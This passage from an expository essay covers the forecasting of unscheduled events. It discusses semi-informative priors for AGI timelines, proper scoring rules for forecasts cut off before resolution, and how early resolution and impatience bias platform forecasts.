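Davidson's own method treats the chance of success on the first trial as a separate choice. If that chance is 1/N, the hazard after n failures is 1/(N + n) in his preferred version, and Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. He calls the resulting forecast a semi-informative prior, because it uses some general knowledge of how hard such projects are but nothing about the state of AI. His central choice is 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. It rests on comparisons with other technologies that scientists set out to build, with the frequency of inventions that transformed work, and with the time mathematicians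 took to settle notable conjectures. He considers all of these arguments fairly weak. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, for different choices:

| Clock starts | First trial 1/2 (Laplace) | First trial 1/100 | First trial 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1945, first digital computer | 17% | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| 1650, philosophers treat thought as symbols | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
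| 5000 BC, people automate some of their work | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

The start date matters much more under Laplace's rule than when the first-trial probability is low, because a few decades of failure are expected when that probability is low. The last row is misleading because it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year today. When Davidson weights years by technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 trials, and the 0.22% in the last column becomes 3.1%.

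He also tries defining a trial by the growth of research effort or of the computing power used to train AI. Both were growing quickly, so each calendar year contains more trials, and the central estimates rise to 8% and 15% respectively. His overall figure for 2036 is about 8%, and other choices he finds plausible give figures from 1% to 18%.

That overall figure starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, which plays the same role as the chance that the volcano is extinct. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 years without AGI raise it from 10% to only 12%. Under Laplace's rule they would raise it to 88%, because the rule makes early success so likely that 64 failures count as strong evidence of impossibility. On its own, Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the event never happening. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses versions by the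 biologist that give this outcome a positive probability and fit common sense better.

One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the framework, objected that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning and that the method is "useless". Davidson agrees that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He compared his results with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models the yearly chance starts very low, peaks and slowly declines, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the chance his method gives. That answers the objection to constant chances fairly well, although he tested only a few such models.

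The more serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the framework leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to the goal and how quickly it is getting there. This evidence can easily outweigh the prior. By late October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, under a different definition, had a median of 2030.

### Whether people's answers fit together

A forecaster who gives a 40% chance that an event will happen in the next three months, and expects the hazard to stay the same, should give 64% for the next six. In early 2012, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that the Assad regime in Syria would fall. Some were asked about the next three months and others about the next six, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% and 41%. Together, these answers imply that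 if the regime survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three.

The superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. With a constant hazard, 15% would become 28%, so their answers imply that the hazard falls modestly, which is quite possible for a regime facing an immediate crisis. This example is unusually stark, and on other questions ordinary forecasters did respond to the length of the period, though not enough.

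People also struggle to adjust for time that passes without an event, even when the question contains all the numbers they need. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the desk problem and an equivalent one about waiting for a bus that may have stopped running. None got the numbers right. Thirty-five saw that the long-run chance should fall, but only 12 also saw that the chance for the next drawer or the next five minutes rises. About two thirds of the answers left one of the two chances unchanged, and one student insisted that the desk's 80% could not change.

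Falk and colleagues redrew the desk with ten equally likely drawers, two of them locked. This helped with the desk problem, which 18 of 54 new students answered correctly, but all 54 then got the bus problem wrong. The result suggests that explaining the principle once will not make forecasters adjust properly for quiet time. It is probably safer to show them the hazards their answers imply, or to have software check that their answers are consistent.

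### What an average rate hides

Compounding yearly chances is correct only if each year's figure takes into account that the earlier years were quiet. Using the same average rate every year ignores this, and gives the wrong answer when good or bad years come in runs. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the next decade is calm, with a 1% yearly risk of a major war, and a 10% chance that it is a decade of crisis, with a 21% yearly risk. The average risk for the first year is 3%. Compounding 3% for ten years gives 26%, but the right answer is 18%, because much of the average risk comes from a crisis that probably won't happen. If the crisis does happen, the chance of war within the decade is 91%.

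The estimated chance of an earthquake can depend on how many past earthquakes the forecaster uses. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between mid-2022 and 2030, assuming that such earthquakes occur independently at a constant average rate. Using only the date of the latest one, in 2015, they got 52%. Using the last three, which all struck between 2010 and 2015, they got 62%, and using the last fourteen, going back to 1906, they got 56%. If the three recent earthquakes had a common cause, they are not independent evidence about the long-run rate, and the 62% estimate gives them too much weight.

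Someone who suspects a shared cause in the war example can ask for the chance of a crisis decade and for the yearly risk with and without one. This takes more work than asking only for the average, but if a forecaster just answers 3%, readers can't tell whether they believe in a steady risk or in a small chance of a very dangerous decade.

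## Scoring a forecast while the event has still not happened

If a forecaster gave an event a 10% chance each year, five years without the event count against the forecast, even though it may still happen in the sixth. Graders can measure this by choosing a cut-off date and scoring the forecast on whether and when the event has happened by then. The score is provisional because they can score the forecast again at a later cut-off. Medical statisticians do something similar with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and flood forecasters do it because their predictions cover only a few days.

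### Two scores with a cut-off

Under the censored log score, the penalty is −ln f(t) if the event happens at time t, before the cut-off c, where f(t) is the probability density the forecast gave to that time. If the event has not happened by c, the penalty is −ln S(c), where S(c) is the forecast probability that the event does not happen by c. If the forecast gives a probability for each year instead of a density, the probability for the year in which the event happened replaces f(t).

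The CRPS becomes the sum of the Brier scores up to the cut-off and no further:

∫₀ᶜ (F(s) − o(s))² ds

Here F(s) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by time s, and o(s) is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 otherwise. Taggart and colleagues call this score the threshold-weighted CRPS because it gives times before the cut-off a weight of one and later times a weight of zero.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance each year, another gives it 3%, and a grader scores both after five years, counting the CRPS once a year:

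| | Log score, 10% a year | Log score, 3% a year | CRPS, 10% a year | CRPS, 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event in five years | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Event in year five | 2.72 | 3.63 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Event in year one | 2.30 | 3.51 | 2.78 | 4.18 |

The 10% forecaster gave five years without the event a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the 3% forecaster gave them 86%. Their penalties are the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, 0.53 and 0.15. If the event instead happens in year five, after four years without it, they had given that outcome probabilities of 6.6% and 2.7%, so their penalties are 2.72 and 3.63. Both scores put the 3% forecaster ahead while the event has not happened and the 10% forecaster ahead if it happens.

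Under the log score, the penalty is slightly smaller if the event happens in year one than if it happens in year five, because both forecasters thought year one slightly more likely. Under the CRPS, the penalty for an event in year one is about five times as large as for one in year five, because each remaining year up to the cut-off adds a penalty for having doubted that the event would have happened by then. The CRPS therefore suits people who care how far off a forecast date was.

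### Why the cut-off keeps the scores proper

At the end of year five, the grader knows either which year the event happened in or that it has not happened yet. The 10% forecaster's beliefs give these six outcomes probabilities of 10%, 9%, 8.1%, 7.3%, 6.6% and 59%. Because the outcomes cover every possibility and the question always gets an answer on time, any strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to someone who reports these probabilities honestly.

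Taggart and colleagues prove the general version in a few lines. They move all the probability that a forecast puts after the cut-off to the cut-off itself, and record the outcome in the same way, so that any later date counts as "at the cut-off". A forecaster's belief about the recorded outcome is then her belief about the date, shortened in this way. A strictly proper rule applied to the shortened forecast and outcome therefore gives her the best expected score only if her shortened forecast matches that shortened belief. The same argument covers forecasts that give "never" a positive probability, since "never" also lies beyond the cut-off.

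In the example, someone who believes the chance is 10% a year expects a log penalty of 1.33 over the five years if she reports 10%, and 1.55 if she reports 3%. But there is a 59% chance that no event occurs, and then an honest report scores worse than the 3% forecast. Honest reporting minimizes her average penalty, but it may not be her best strategy if the only prize goes to whoever is leading on the cut-off date. The argument also assumes that she is not impatient for payment, the problem Hoga and Lehmann describe.

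### One score for each year

The probability of four quiet years followed by an event is the product of five yearly probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The censored log score is therefore the sum of five ordinary log scores, one for each year's forecast of whether the event will happen that year, given that it has not happened yet. Each quiet year adds a penalty of 0.105 for the 10% forecaster and 0.030 for the 3% forecaster. The year of the event adds 2.303 and 3.507, respectively. The 10% forecaster's total is 4 × 0.105 + 2.303 = 2.72, as before.

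*Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (2019) credits Brown with noticing this equivalence in 1975. *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025) explains that the equivalence has made yearly or monthly models popular in machine learning, because a program that can learn to answer yes/no questions can also learn to forecast dates.

The split is just as convenient for a forecasting tournament, because the organizer can add a score every January without revising the old ones, and forecasters can change their hazards for the coming year as news arrives. The cut-off CRPS also grows year by year, but its parts overlap. A forecaster who gave far too much probability to the first year has that error in her cumulative probability for every later year, and is penalized for it again each year until the event happens.

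The difference between two forecasters' log scores also shows how strongly the evidence favors one over the other. After five quiet years, the 3% forecaster leads by 0.37. Since e^0.37 is about 1.45, five quiet years are 1.45 times as likely if she is right as they are if the 10% forecaster is right, which is weak evidence. A single event would move the difference by 1.20 in the other direction, and the 3% forecaster needs 17 quiet years to build a lead larger than that.

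We can now also provisionally score the Metaculus forecast of a 25% chance that general AI would arrive before 10 October 2026. Its censored log penalty is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. A forecaster who had said 5% would have received a penalty of 0.05, and the difference is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of only 1.27 to 1 in her favor.

### Two tempting mistakes

Some simpler ways of scoring unfinished forecasts look reasonable and give the wrong answer. Taggart and colleagues demonstrated this with their 10,000 simulated product failures. Each product's lifetime was the sum of three random parts that lasted three months, two months and one month on average. The five simulated forecasters differed in what they knew about these parts:

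- Lucy knew only how lifetimes vary across all products.
- Muli also knew the length of the first part for each product.
- Hannah knew the first two parts and judged the third correctly.
- Penny knew as much as Hannah, but thought that the third part averaged half a month.
- Omar also knew as much as Hannah, but thought that the third part averaged three months.

A sound score should put Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy. The table gives the average penalties under several methods:

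| | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS after every product has failed | 1.374 | 0.949 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 |
| CRPS, only products that failed within 4 months | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| Survival-CRPS at 2 months | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| CRPS cut off at 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| CRPS cut off at 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |
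| Censored log score at 6 months | 1.475 | 1.140 | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.786 |
| Censored log score at 12 months | 2.243 | 1.827 | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 |

The method in the second row waits four months and scores only the products that have failed by then, about 21% of the total. Penny scores better than Hannah, 0.237 to 0.315, although Penny's forecasts are consistently too early. Products that fail within four months tend to be ones whose third part happened to be short, so Penny's early forecasts fit this group better than accurate forecasts would. Hannah gets no credit for the many products that she correctly expected to last longer.

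If a grader scores a forecast only when the event happens before the cut-off, a forecaster does best by reporting what she would believe if she knew that it would. The aircraft in the earlier example has a 20% chance of first flying in each of three years and a 40% chance of never flying. If it flies, an honest forecaster gets a log penalty of 1.61. She could reduce the penalty to 1.10 by assigning one third to each year and zero to "never". An accuracy table that includes only date questions that have already resolved favors forecasts of early dates in the same way.

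The third row shows the survival-CRPS, which Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) proposed as an alternative to the log score for training programs that predict when patients will die. The log score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that it can push such programs towards vague predictions. If a patient dies during the study, the survival-CRPS is the ordinary CRPS over all time. If she is still alive at the end, it includes only the penalties up to that point. *Countdown Regression* reports that the new score produced sharper predictions that were still well calibrated, and states that it is proper.

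Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that this score is not proper, because the years after the cut-off count only if the event has already happened. Suppose the cut-off is at five years, and the forecaster who believes in 10% a year reports her true figures for those years but then claims that the event is certain to happen by the end of the sixth. If the event does not happen within five years, the false claim does not affect her penalty. If it does, the claim lowers her penalty by 1.49, because an honest forecast would still have given some probability in later years that the event had not happened. The event has a 41% chance of happening within five years, so the claim lowers her expected penalty by 0.61.

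Rindt and colleagues built an example to expose this weakness. Lower scores are better, but the survival-CRPS was 3.88 for the true distribution and 1.65 for a false one. The censored log score ranked them correctly, at 0.51 and 0.63 respectively. Scoring the forecast only up to the cut-off, whether or not the event has happened, fixes the CRPS, as in the fourth and fifth rows of the table.

The four sound methods in the lower rows all put Hannah first, but they disagree about Omar and Muli. The CRPS puts Omar ahead of Muli with a six-month cut-off and behind him with a twelve-month one. Omar's extra knowledge helps him with early failures, but his habit of predicting failure too late hurts him more at longer horizons. The log score puts Omar ahead at both cut-offs. A proper score guarantees the top place only to the forecaster whose probabilities are right, so organizers comparing imperfect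 forecasters should choose the score and the cut-off before they see any results.

The method also works outside simulations. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology uses to predict when rivers in the Nepean–Hawkesbury catchment will flood. The forecasts were issued at 665 times between May 2024 and July 2025, and each covered seven days. In more than 81% of cases, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the week. The cut-off CRPS still distinguished the systems, with average penalties of 3.29 and 3.74 hours for minor floods and 0.62 and 0.82 hours for moderate ones. For major floods the penalties were only 0.001 and 0.009 hours. Because there were so few major floods, this last difference probably reflects false alarms more than skill at timing a real flood.

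### Medians, intervals and means

Many forecasters give only a median date or a range, which a grader can score with the quantile loss. For a median, the penalty is half the gap between the forecast date and the actual date. For a 90th percentile, each year the forecast is too early adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each year it is too late adds 0.1. A forecaster therefore minimizes their expected penalty by reporting the date by which they think the event is 90% likely to have happened.

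With a cut-off, the grader replaces any later date with the cut-off, both in the forecast and in the outcome. Suppose the cut-off is 2040, the penalty is half the gap between the forecaster's median and the outcome, and two forecasters give medians of 2035 and 2045. If the event happens in 2032, their penalties are 1.5 and 4 years. If it has not happened by 2040, the penalties are 2.5 years and zero. The second forecaster would have received the same penalties if she had said 2060, or that the event would probably never happen.

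This is proper because a median does not depend on the details of the distribution beyond it. If the median falls before the cut-off, the part of the distribution before the cut-off determines it. If it falls later, the grader needs to know only that. The same is true of any percentile. It is also true of a range between two percentiles, such as the middle half of a forecast, which a grader can score by adding the two quantile losses.

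The score may still provide very little information when most of the dates fall after the cut-off. In the simulation, Lucy's and Muli's 90th percentiles both lay beyond six months for about 97% of products. Muli knew more, but the difference between their scores at that cut-off was not significant even with 10,000 products. Taggart and colleagues had to simulate 500,000 to find a significant difference. Someone who asks for the year by which general AI is 90% likely should not expect to learn much from a provisional score after five years.

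Means are worse, because no scoring method with a cut-off can always reward forecasters for reporting their true mean. Suppose two forecasters both give an event a 90% chance of happening in year 1 and a 10% chance of happening after a cut-off in year 10. One puts the late date at year 11, and the other puts it at year 61. Their mean dates are year 2 and year 7. Both means fall before the cut-off, but the forecasters assign identical probabilities to everything a grader could observe by year 10. Any given report therefore has the same expected score for both of them, so the scoring method cannot make year 2 the best report for one and year 7 the best for the other.

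Taggart and colleagues prove that this failure is general, and it affects any project that publishes an expected date. Publishing the most likely year instead is not a safe substitute, because on a continuous timeline no score makes the peak of a distribution the best report, even after every event has happened.

### When observation stops at different times

So far, the cut-off has been the same for every case. It varies when patients in a medical study join at different times, move away or stop answering letters, or when questions in a large forecasting project open years apart. Statisticians call this random censoring.

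The formula for the log score stays the same, and the grader uses each case's own last date of observation. To prove that the score remains proper, Rindt and colleagues first treat the cut-off as fixed, so that the earlier argument applies, and then average over all the cut-offs that might have occurred. An honest forecast is best for each possible cut-off, so it is also best on average.

Under the CRPS, if an event happens in year three, the grader still has to add penalties for later years up to the cut-off, and she may not know when the cut-off would have been. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, solve this by averaging over the possible cut-offs. If half of the cases under observation in year three would still have been under observation in year five, they halve the penalty for year five. The log score doesn't have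 this problem because it adds nothing after the event.

The Brier score for a single date has a related problem. If a patient leaves a study after two years, nobody knows whether she was alive after five. The usual remedy gives more weight to the patients who stayed, so that if half have left, each of the others counts twice. Rindt and colleagues show that this can fail if some types of patient leave sooner than others and the weights don't account for this. In their example, a false forecast got 0.204 and the true one 0.220, where lower is better. Separate weights for each type of patient can solve this, but the grader then needs a good model of who leaves.

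Forecasts that divide time into blocks create another difficulty, which Yanagisawa (2023) describes in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*. If a forecast gives 10% to the whole of 2031 and observation stops in June, the grader does not know how much of the 10% belongs to the first half of the year. Yanagisawa's scores use a weight to divide it, and he proves that they are proper when the weight is correct. However, the correct weight depends on the true distribution, which is what the forecasters are trying to estimate. A tournament can largely avoid this problem by placing its cut-offs at the ends of the periods it asks about.

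Calculating the weights from the forecast being scored is a shortcut that can give a false forecast a better score than the true distribution. Jonkers and colleagues tested it in simulations with four patterns of censoring, each time comparing the true distribution with four false ones. With these weights, the log score ranked the true distribution second in three of the four patterns. The Brier score and a CRPS for grouped dates ranked it last in a pattern where the researchers had designed the false forecasts to exploit the weakness. Their own scores, which used weights that did not depend on the forecast, ranked it first every time.

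All of these results assume that when observation ends is unrelated to when the event happens, at least among cases that look alike on the available information. Suppose that volcanoes have a 10% chance of erupting each year, but observers evacuate before half of the eruptions and record only that the volcano had not erupted when they left. The records then show eruptions at about half the true rate, and a forecaster who says 5% will score better than one who says 10%.

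Jonkers and colleagues face this problem in their study of kidney injury in intensive care. Observation ends when a patient leaves the unit or dies. They know exactly when that happens, but it may still depend on the patient's risk of kidney injury, because severe illness could make both kidney injury and an early death more likely. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that researchers generally cannot tell from the data whether the assumption of independence holds. They reviewed 92 papers on predicting the timing of events and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims, often without stating their assumptions about censoring.

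A cut-off date announced in advance satisfies the assumption because the date cannot depend on how events turn out. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold if the organizer waits for a calm period before publishing scores, or if the event would leave no one to grade the forecasts, as human extinction would.

Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) show in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that the censored log score and the weighted Brier score can both stop being proper if the event may never happen and observation may never end. In their analysis, cases with neither an event nor an end of observation drop out of the average, and a forecast of "never" would have done well in those cases. Suppose half of all cases never have the event and a fifth would never leave observation, so that 10% do neither. At a date that 70% of cases reach without the event and 60% reach without leaving observation,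 the survival forecast that scores best under their Brier formula is 64%, although the true figure is 70%.

The bias disappears if either probability is zero. Zobolas and colleagues warn that the problem may also arise in studies that end on a fixed date. But a grader can prevent it by scoring every case still open on that date as "not yet", so that no case drops out.

### "Later" and "never"

Two forecasts that agree up to the cut-off get the same provisional score, whatever happens. No sound score with a cut-off in 2100 or earlier can separate the two Mars forecasters who split the same 43% differently between "later" and "never", because such a score uses only their probabilities up to the cut-off. Jonkers and colleagues point out that no score based on two years of observation can strictly reward the right five-year probability, since that probability depends on extrapolation.

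A model that forecasts well before the cut-off will not necessarily forecast well after it. Jonkers and colleagues trained several models on simulated data in which they had hidden the later event times. Their own method scored best on the data they had left visible, but some of the other models scored better than it did against the complete event times.

A provisional score can give indirect evidence about "never" if the forecaster's reasoning also affects the early years. Compare a forecaster who gives a volcano a 5% chance of erupting every year with one who allows for extinction, as in the earlier volcano example, and so lowers her hazard as quiet years pass:

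| Quiet years | Log penalty, 5% every year | Log penalty, 50% extinct, otherwise 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

After twenty years without an eruption, the forecaster who allowed for extinction is clearly ahead because her forecast hazard fell over time. But a third forecaster could have given the same hazards for those twenty years while believing that the volcano was certain to erupt in year 21, and the two would have the same score until then.

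Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate the cured share of patients from the level at which the survival curve flattens. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging by eye whether the curve has flattened can lead researchers to overestimate the cured share, because a study may end before the late relapses begin. According to *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), researchers cannot estimate a unique cured share when follow-up is insufficient. For a single unscheduled event, a later cut-off still leaves the forecasts untested beyond that date.

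## How early resolution distorts incentives and track records

A question about an unscheduled event, such as a Moon landing, can often resolve "yes" long before it could resolve "no". A platform's scoring formula may give too much weight to the days just before an early event, or the platform may award points sooner if the event happens. Either gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, which can bias their forecasts. Early resolution also distorts the track record, which includes events that happened early but not questions that are still open, so even accurate forecasts can look biased.

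### Averaging over the days a question was open

Forecasters on most platforms can revise a forecast as often as they like, so a score has to combine several forecasts on one question. One way is to score each day's forecast against the eventual answer and average over the days the question was open. Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the forecasting company Good Judgment, scored forecasts this way. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that this method is not proper when the event can end the question early.

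In their example, a question can stay open for a year. A forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that the event will happen at the end of the second week, and that otherwise it won't happen at all. She reports q for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life, and her Brier penalty is (1 − q)². If it doesn't, they are 2 weeks out of 52, and her penalty is (2/52) × q². Her expected penalty is therefore

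0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

which is lowest at q = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.035), or 74%. Exaggerating costs her little if the event doesn't happen, because fifty weeks of correct zeros dilute the mistake. If the event does happen, nothing dilutes the benefit.

More generally, suppose she gives a probability p to the event happening at the end of the first fraction f of the question's life, and no chance to it happening later. Her best opening report is p / (p + (1 − p)f), which approaches 100% as f shrinks, however small p is. For a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of the event on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen calculate a best report of 99.86%. They seem to have entered 1% as 1 instead of 0.01. The correct figure is 88%, which is still far above the forecaster's belief of 1%.

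Metaculus avoids the problem by averaging over every day up to the scheduled closing date and counting each day after an early resolution as zero. It calls this score truncation. The table shows the expected Brier penalties in the example under both methods:

| Report for the first two weeks | Average over open days | Average over the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (her belief) | 0.081 | 0.003 |
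| 74% | 0.026 | 0.019 |

Truncation works because each day becomes a separate question with a fixed weight. On day five, the forecaster knows the question is still open, so that day will count for 1/365 of her score whatever happens later, and she does best to report what she believes that day. If the platform instead divides by the number of open days, day five counts for more when the event comes soon afterwards. Metaculus notes that days could have different weights if the platform fixed them in advance. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues propose giving later days more weight in *Individual foresight* (2025), because forecasting gets easier as evidence comes in. For an unscheduled event, these weights would have to be based on the scheduled closing date, not the day the event happens.

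Truncation can leave correct forecasts with very few points. On Metaculus' scale, higher is better and a 50% forecast earns zero. An 80% forecast earns 68 points if the event happens, but only 6.8 if it happens ten days into a 100-day question. According to Sempere and Lawsen, this surprised new users so often that Metaculus added an explanation to its help pages.

Truncation also relies on forecasters updating their forecasts. In the earlier example of an event with a 3% chance each year, the honest forecast falls from 26% to 3% over nine quiet years. If a forecaster answers only once, her forecast still counts in every year that begins without the event, so her best single report is a weighted average of the honest forecasts for each year, about 16%. Averaging over open days would have made 26% her best report, because the average of identical scores is just that score. Truncation therefore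 removes the incentive to start high and cut the forecast later, but it encourages people who never update to report probabilities that are too low.

Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) introduced time-averaged scores, partly to deal with early resolutions. For a while the site also awarded a 50% bonus for a forecaster's final forecast, but only if the question closed before it resolved. When an event could happen early, the bonus gave extra weight to cases where it had not happened by the time the question closed. Metaculus later dropped the bonus, partly to make its scoring more consistent.

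### Did the flawed average change any forecasts?

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised it during the US intelligence tournament where its method first became known, but other participants voted against a correction. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper rule. Foretell, another public site with the flawed rule, later became part of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed and is now a read-only archive. It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has changed its rule since 2021. If it still averages scores only over the days a question is open, the proof still applies.

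There is little evidence that the flaw changed people's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point to the crowd's high initial probability that Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. He had been in office for 2,346 days, and the time-based version of Laplace's rule gives someone who has served that long a 7% chance of leaving within the next six months. But forecasters may have had good reasons to think he was in trouble, and this is only one question. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone exaggerated deliberately. Starting high could become a habit without that, because people who happened to do it would rise up the rankings and others would learn it from their scores.

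A bad rule could do damage beyond individual forecasts. It may promote the wrong people, because Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of the public site. Schuler and colleagues list 22 tournament studies, 19 of which measured accuracy by averaging Brier scores over the days on which people could forecast.

The flaw may also have influenced some of the advice from this research. The Good Judgment team extremized its combined forecasts, pushing them towards 0% or 100%. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and no chance after that. Averaged over open days, a report of 75% for the first half has an expected penalty of 0.150, against 0.168 for the true 60%. An ordinary Brier score would give expected penalties of 0.263 for 75% and 0.240 for 60%. So the flawed average can reward extremizing even when the original forecast was exactly right.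 Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on published results is small, and extremizing can be useful for other reasons, such as when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence.

### Forecasters who want their points soon

Score truncation fixes how much each day counts, but the forecaster still gets her points sooner if the event happens. One of Foretell's top forecasters commented on a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He wrote that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points and that a "no" was probably five years away, adding, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then." Hoga and Lehmann worked out what an impatient forecaster should report.

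In their example, Alice leads Bob 1–0 in a best-of-three series. Alice could win the series in the second game, but Bob can't win it before the third. A forecaster believes that Alice will win the series with probability p, and e is the part of p that comes from winning in the second game. As soon as the series ends, the forecaster receives a fixed reward minus her Brier penalty. She values a payment after the second game at 1 + r times the same payment after the third. If she reports q, her expected penalty, weighted by how much she cares about each payment, is

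e(1 + r)(1 − q)² + (p − e)(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The first two terms add up to (p + er)(1 − q)². Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)q = (p + er)(1 − q), so her best report is

q = (p + er) / (1 + er)

If a forecaster believes that Alice has a 50% chance of winning overall, including a 20% chance of winning in the second game, and the forecaster's discount rate r is 50%, she should report 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55%. The distortion disappears if she is patient or if the event can't happen early. If the question asks whether Bob will win, only "no" can come early, and she should report about 45%. The formula is the same for the log score and every other strictly proper rule, because impatience has the same effect as multiplying the probability of an early win by 1 + r and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

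Hoga and Lehmann also prove a version for date distributions. Suppose a forecaster's true date distribution is F(t), and the platform applies the CRPS when the event happens, or at the deadline if it hasn't happened. If she discounts a payment at time T by a factor of e^(−rT), the report with the lowest expected discounted penalty is

G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)]

Here E is an average over her own beliefs, and T is the deadline if the event comes later or never. G(t) is never lower than F(t), so she overstates the probability that the event will have happened by each date. To find her best report, she multiplies the probability of each date by the present value of a payment on that date, then scales the results to add up to 100%. The table does this for the aircraft forecast from the first section, with a deadline at the end of year three:

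| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Not by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Best report, discount rate 10% a year | 22.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Best report, discount rate 50% a year | 33.3% | 22.2% | 14.8% | 29.6% |

The distortion is small with an ordinary discount rate and a three-year deadline, but it can be enormous when the deadline is distant. Suppose someone thinks that general AI has a 50% chance of arriving at the end of 2031 and otherwise won't arrive before the Metaculus question closes in 2199. At a discount rate of 5% a year, her best report for 2031 is 99.97% rather than 50%. This example isn't evidence that anyone on Metaculus reasons this way, and the small probability that its users place beyond 2199 may be sincere.

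### Testing for impatience on Metaculus

Researchers can't observe what forecasters privately believe, so Hoga and Lehmann looked at calibration. If impatience matters, forecasts should be too high on questions that can resolve early only as "yes", and about right for scheduled events. Hoga and Lehmann compared these two groups among the Metaculus questions from 2015 to August 2024 that they had sorted by hand. When forecasters said 25%, the scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and the unscheduled ones 17.1%.

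This gap could have arisen because different people answer the two kinds of question. Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's answers across the two kinds, using 202 people who had made at least 80 forecasts on at least 40 events of each kind. Elections made up 25% of the forecasts about scheduled events but only 3% of the others, so they also reweighted the forecasts to balance the topics. The gap remained after both adjustments.

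The table shows the average forecasts implied by their fitted lines:

| How often the events happened | Average forecast, scheduled | Average forecast, unscheduled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

The last figure is impossible for a real forecast. It appears because Hoga and Lehmann fitted straight lines and because even the unscheduled events that forecasters considered nearly certain happened less than 90% of the time. Miscalibration added 0.0023 to the average Brier penalty for scheduled events and about 0.011 for unscheduled ones.

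These forecasts were too high, and the gap is too large and consistent to dismiss as chance. It is less certain that impatience caused it. In the two-period formula, moving a forecast from 32.9% to 36.4% requires a discount rate of at least 17% between an early and a late answer, but the median forecast in the data was only 118 days ahead. Discounting that much over so short a period would be extreme impatience about money, though perhaps not about points on a website that a user may soon stop visiting.

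Impatience alone also doesn't explain the shape of the gap. A forecaster who is certain that an event will happen has nothing to exaggerate, so the gap should close as beliefs approach 100%, but in the fitted lines it keeps growing. Impatience should also matter more for forecasts made further ahead. When Hoga and Lehmann kept only each person's first forecast on a question, the slopes of the two lines differed by 0.124, and when they kept only the last, by 0.115. The larger value for first forecasts is consistent with impatience, but the change between 0.115 and 0.124 is well within the margin of error.

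Hoga and Lehmann's best argument that impatience biases forecasts comes from questions on which only "no" could come early, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts on these questions tended to be too low, as the theory predicts, though the pattern was less clear and most of the questions were about competitions. Hoga and Lehmann argue that an ordinary cognitive bias would be unlikely to reverse direction when the wording changes. The reversal does rule out a general tendency to say "yes". But it could also arise because people expect change too soon, which would lead them to overestimate the chances of both an early war and an early exit from a tournament.

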